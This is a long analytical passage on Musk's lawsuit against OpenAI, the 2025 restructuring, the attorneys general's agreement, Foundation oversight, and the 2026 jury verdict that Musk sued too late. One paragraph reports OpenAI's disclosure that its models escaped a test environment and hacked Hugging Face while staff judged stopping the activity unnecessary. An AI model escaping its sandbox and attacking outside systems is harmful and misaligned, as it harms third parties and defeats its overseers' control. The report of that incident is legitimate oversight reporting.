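Gonzalez Rogers's order of 29 July 2025 concerned OpenAI's legal defenses, not control of the company. OpenAI had pleaded 55 affirmative defenses, which are reasons a defendant should win even if the accusations are true, and Musk asked her to strike them all. In two pages she struck sixteen and complained that both sides had "over-litigated this case", as Law360 reported. The sixteen included arguments that Musk had behaved badly himself, had consented to what OpenAI did, and had sued too late. The order did OpenAI little lasting damage, since the company won in 2026 on the ground that Musk had sued too late.

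On 9 October Musk dropped his implied contract claim in favour of unjust enrichment. Eight days later, in its motion for summary judgment on the charitable trust claim, OpenAI (2025) challenged Musk's standing as a settlor, the point on which the March order had favoured him most. It argued that he had never given cash to OpenAI directly. He had given the money to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which take legal ownership of gifts and allow donors an immediate tax deduction, and to YC, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor (an organisation that accepts deductible gifts for a project without its own tax exemption). A federal appeals court had held in *Pinkert v. Schwab* (2022) that a donor to a donor-advised fund could not sue it for mismanaging his contributions. OpenAI added that no California court had adopted the Third Restatement's rule on settlors, and that even this rule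 covered only gifts made for a specific purpose.

Ten days later, OpenAI agreed in the MOU that the nonprofit "holds charitable assets in California". This statement is consistent with the motion, which was mainly about whether a donor, rather than an attorney general, could enforce a trust.

OpenAI closed the deal without waiting for the hearing on the motion, due on 7 January 2026, or the trial, due that March. Musk does not seem to have asked for another injunction after losing in March 2025. OpenAI's case summary in its October motion does not mention one, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported only the March refusal. Neither is a complete court record, but an emergency motion against a deal this large would have been news. Other opponents went to the attorneys general. Public Citizen's *Letter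 to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, for example, urged both to reject the plan.

Under paragraph 23 of the MOU, headed "No impact on any other case", the agreement does not determine either party's rights in any other litigation. OpenAI therefore could not treat Bonta's decision as a ruling that it had kept its promises to Musk, and Bonta admitted nothing that would bind him in another dispute. Musk was not a party, so the MOU could not have taken away his rights anyway. The paragraph does not name his case, and lawyers put similar language in many agreements, so it is poor evidence that the lawsuit influenced the terms.

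### Comparing the terms with the March order

In March, Gonzalez Rogers had written about OpenAI's charitable purpose, private enrichment and the public's money. The October terms best match her concern about charitable purpose, since they preserve the mission and the nonprofit's power over the company. But Jennings says both had been her priorities since October 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Financial Times* reported on 17 February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. If so, the idea behind the Class N stock predates the March order, and Musk's bid contributed to it.

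The match is incomplete even on charitable purpose. The judge had cited a promise in OpenAI's founding certificate to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". OpenAI's 2020 certificate replaced this with a promise to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. The MOU kept the mission as it stood in 2025, and the attorneys general did not restore the older wording.

The terms on private enrichment include conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors, but the deal removed the limit on what investors could earn. If the March order had driven the negotiations, one would expect more resistance to removing that limit. Bonta's insistence on fair terms for the nonprofit roughly corresponds to the judge's concern about public money, but the MOU doesn't mention the tax subsidy she had discussed. In the MOU, Bonta relied on California's charity-supervision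 statute, not on the judge's order.

The order had little influence on the safety terms, which critics valued most. Musk's motion was about emails, donations and competition, so the judge had no reason to consider who should be able to halt a model's release. The officials' own letter about ChatGPT is a much more likely influence.

Chan Loui had thought in March that the ruling might help the attorneys general, but the people who assessed the deal in October mostly credited others. Bret Taylor said OpenAI had "made several changes" because of its discussions with the two offices. Not For Private Gain thanked the signatories of its open letter, former employees, other advocates and the attorneys general, but not Musk or the judge. This omission is only weak evidence, since advocates like credit for their own campaigns. Lovely, who in March had called the ruling potentially the biggest obstacle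 to OpenAI's plan, now called the lawsuit "the last real unknown" and noted that investors weren't worried enough to hold back their money. SoftBank had just approved its remaining $22.5 billion.

Musk may also have helped the two attorneys general by warning them about the for-profit plan, which he could do without a judge. Law360 reported that, in his defense against OpenAI's counterclaims, he described some of the conduct at issue as such warnings.

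### Whether the Foundation is really in control

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, but his return within days supports Weissman's claim more than it refutes it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, objected more specifically that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to remove themselves for putting too much weight on profit.

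OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", which is not unreasonable, since Foundation directors who never took part in the company's decisions would know less about what they were meant to control. Another former employee, Todor Markov, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He thought the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission partly solved the problem, since the attorneys general could enforce it. Jennings said the commitments reinforced "guardrails" on the technology. Delaware's governor also welcomed the agreement, saying it ensured that OpenAI remained a nonprofit (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

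Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He argued that control was worth 20–40% of the company, before counting the profits above the old caps. His argument about control is convincing only to the extent that the nonprofit gave it up, which is disputed. His argument about the lost profits is harder to answer. Lovely agreed that even with the warrant, the nonprofit would end up with much less if OpenAI became enormously successful.

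Not For Private Gain took a middle position, calling the final deal "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That assessment seems right, and much of the disagreement comes from people comparing the deal with different alternatives.

### The first year

The best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified at the 2026 trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a review that September, along with a less reassuring answer from Taylor. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety".

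The review rated five of the twenty commitments as kept and eight as presumably kept. It rated three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise of resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. Its main concern was that the Foundation had hired people to give away money but, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody to help oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

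Much of this concern came from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier problems. If it had not, the power to halt a release was of little use, because the damage happened before any release.

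On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director serving only on the Foundation's board, meeting the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano said he would serve on the safety committee and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. It also accused OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement. That omission does not by itself break the promise to keep the mission unchanged, because the purpose clause that OpenAI quoted from its 2020 certificate does not mention safety.

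A bylaw change may matter more. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's account of evidence from Musk's expert David Schizer, reported that firing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could still replace directors who refused to remove the chief executive, but that would be slower and more conspicuous than firing Altman was in 2023.

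Bonta did go to court, but over the hacking. He opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, alleging that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A state could make such allegations against a company with no connection to a charity, so the lawsuit does not necessarily test the MOU.

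A stock market listing would test the Class N stock more directly. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one. New shareholders could not take away the Foundation's special rights without its approval, and Bonta would get 21 days' notice of any material reduction in them. But the Foundation's board decides whether to keep those rights, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would be selling the shares.

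## The 2026 trial and the completed recapitalization

The two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, but their agreement bound only their own offices. Musk's charitable trust claim had not yet gone to trial when the deal closed, and if he had standing as a settlor, he could ask a federal judge to undo the new structure.

### The January 2026 opinion

Gonzalez Rogers heard OpenAI's motion for summary judgment on 7 January 2026. According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, she said there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury. She denied the motion eight days later. Her full opinion, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, expands on the footnote about standing in her March 2025 order.

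OpenAI had argued that California never adopted the Third Restatement's rule allowing settlors to sue. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California's Supreme Court had let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust enforce it since *Holt* (1964), partly because leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general was impractical. In *L.B. Research* (2005), a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery sued UCLA's foundation for failing to fill it as agreed. The court held that the attorney general's power to enforce the trust did not take away the donor's. The October agreements therefore could not protect OpenAI from Musk, because a donor who has a right to sue alongside the state keeps it when the state decides not to object.

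She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost his interest by giving through donor-advised funds. Unlike the donor in *Pinkert*, who was suing the manager of his fund over its fees, Musk was suing the charity to which the funds had sent his money on his advice. Barring such donors, she wrote, would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

None of this meant that Musk had proved a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can. OpenAI said that Musk's gifts were general. Musk testified that he had attached two terms, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether he had. She added that a term can count even if it matches what the charity already does, since a gift to a research hospital for medical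 research still creates a trust. The "toss-up" that had cost Musk an injunction in March 2025 was plenty for a trial. (Her discussion of standing calls Musk "the settlor of the trust", as if its existence were settled, but the next part of the opinion leaves that question open.)

The most damaging new evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a type of for-profit company). He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. They help a fraud claim more than a trust claim, because they record what Brockman wanted in 2017, not the terms on which Musk had been giving money since 2016.

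All four remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went forward: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. The only claim to survive against Microsoft was that it had knowingly assisted a breach. The evidence for that claim included a plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One of the plan's aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", the risk that a charity ends up serving private interests. So OpenAI was considering the most disputed feature of its December 2024 plan almost three years before it published that plan, and two years before Musk first sued.

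The opinion came eleven weeks after the recapitalization closed, but it discusses neither that deal nor the May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control. The latest event in its factual account is a nonbinding September 2025 agreement under which Microsoft might exchange its investments for shares in the planned PBC. The omissions are understandable because OpenAI had filed its motion before the deal closed, and the motion concerned what Musk had given, on what terms, and when he learned that something was wrong.

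### What Musk asked the court to undo

Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any money he won go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) listed three things that he wanted:

- up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, paid to the Foundation;
- the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts;
- the dismantling of the for-profit company.

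Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, described the last request as an unwinding of the for-profit structure. That request is hard to reconcile with the first, because dismantling the business would have put the value of the Foundation's stake at risk. OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly cited that stake during the trial, when it was worth about $200 billion. A payment alone could have left the October structure in place, with a much richer charity at the top.

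Gonzalez Rogers kept the question of remedies for herself and began hearing evidence on it on the morning the jury was deliberating. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the first witness was C. Paul Wazzan, an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. About an hour into his testimony, the clerk interrupted with news of a verdict, and the judge never had to decide on remedies. devtake, a small technology site, quoted her telling one of Musk's experts that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts". The remark suggests she doubted the sums, but it doesn't show whether she would have broken up the company, and press accounts of the hearing record no view from her on that.

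### The trial and the verdict

Musk dropped both fraud claims on 25 April, leaving the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims and the claim against Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In February the two sides had fought over whether jurors should hear about the attorneys general's approvals, which jurors might have taken as proof that OpenAI had done nothing wrong.

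The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) described the case as mainly about how OpenAI moved its intellectual property and employees into the for-profit while Microsoft invested $13 billion. Those events happened between 2019 and 2023, well before the recapitalization. Musk's lawyers relied on a 2015 message in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, that the charity had spent it years ago, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor.

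On 18 May, the nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. and by 10:23 had unanimously found that Musk sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, but she accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot".

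Some reports wrongly applied that last remark to Musk's planned appeal. The judge was talking about the claims in front of her, since only the appeals court could dismiss an appeal. The confusion probably began with a Reuters account, relayed by Goldman, that placed the quotation right after her suggestion that an appeal would be difficult.

### When the clock started

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cutoff dates were counted back from his federal complaint, but Microsoft's was later because it joined the case later. devtake gave the three cutoff dates, which match these time limits and the dates Musk sued.

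| Claim | Time limit | Musk sued | Too late if the clock started before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Assisting the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Under California's discovery rule, the limitations period can start when the plaintiff learns of the wrong, or should have learned of it, rather than when the wrong happens. Musk said it started around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023, because the breach was not complete or apparent to him until then. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when he stopped his quarterly donations, and to 2019, when it set up the for-profit.

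The undisputed facts in the January opinion helped both sides. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. But the 2019 message said that investors "should never expect a profit", and nothing suggested that Altman told Musk the cap on profits exceeded $250 billion or that "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved. The fact most damaging to Musk is his public comment in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is difficult to reconcile with a claim that he did not suspect a problem until 2023.

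Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss claims as filed too late, in May 2025 and again in January 2026. Her acceptance of the verdict is consistent with those rulings, because in them she had to ask whether Musk's version of events could be true, while the jurors could decide that it wasn't.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the timing questions on the verdict form. Reports differ on whether they answered one for Microsoft. Law360 began its report by saying that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching a trust, which overstates the result. The finding means roughly that if OpenAI broke a trust, Musk knew or should have known enough to sue before the cutoff. Jurors could agree on that whether they thought OpenAI had looted a charity or that there was never a trust at all.

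The verdict is even less informative about the recapitalization. That deal closed in October 2025, more than a year after Musk filed his complaint, so he could not have been three years late in challenging it. The verdict makes sense only because his case was about the earlier for-profit and its deals with Microsoft. The jurors were not asked whether the new structure would count as a separate breach with its own limitations period.

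### "Calendar technicality"

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality". In another post, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. The Ringer (2026) reported that he later deleted that post. It also doubted that a statute of limitations is a technicality.

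William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

Musk is right that nobody decided the merits. But in complaining about quiet looting, he ignores the discovery rule, which covers wrongs that the plaintiff could not have known about. He lost because the jurors did not believe that this one was hidden from him for long enough. Savitt is right to call that a finding about facts, and lateness is a complete defense. The rest of Savitt's description goes too far, because a plaintiff can sue late without a bad motive. The jurors did not reach OpenAI's separate defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

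### The promised appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but the article reports only the announcement. Gonzalez Rogers had told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether she entered a final judgment or whether Musk filed his appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a July notice of appeal to the same court, but in a different lawsuit.

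A long delay without an appeal would not show that Musk had given up, because a party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge makes an exception. In January, Gonzalez Rogers listed a second phase of the case, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

An appeal would probably be narrow. The judge had suggested that it would also be difficult, because the timing question was factual and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expected the Ninth Circuit to focus almost entirely on when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, the most likely result would be further proceedings on whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI broke it, which would still leave him far from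 undoing the recapitalization.

### What the verdict meant for the new structure

James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), said the verdict removed "the single largest legal threat to a public offering". Three days after the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to file for a stock market listing within days or weeks. The threat may have come more from what Musk was asking for than from his chances of getting it. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* had written during the first week of the trial that most legal analysts considered Musk's case weak.

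Murray and Andhov, who teach law in Australia and New Zealand, were less satisfied. They wrote that the Foundation controls the company in form, but that in practice OpenAI is "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder", and that the courts have indefinitely put off deciding which it really is. They also thought the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. That seems true of Musk, whose rivalry with OpenAI gave the company's lawyers their most persuasive narrative. "Indefinitely" may be too strong, because the verdict did not limit what either attorney general could do.

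In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, the donors' group Philanthropy Roundtable also regretted the lack of an answer, particularly on how donors should regard a charity that controls a huge business. The group promotes a model law giving donors the right to sue over how charities use their gifts. Musk lost, but the jury's verdict on timing did not disturb Gonzalez Rogers's ruling that he could sue as a donor. The next donor to sue a charity will certainly cite that ruling, though other judges are free to disagree with it.
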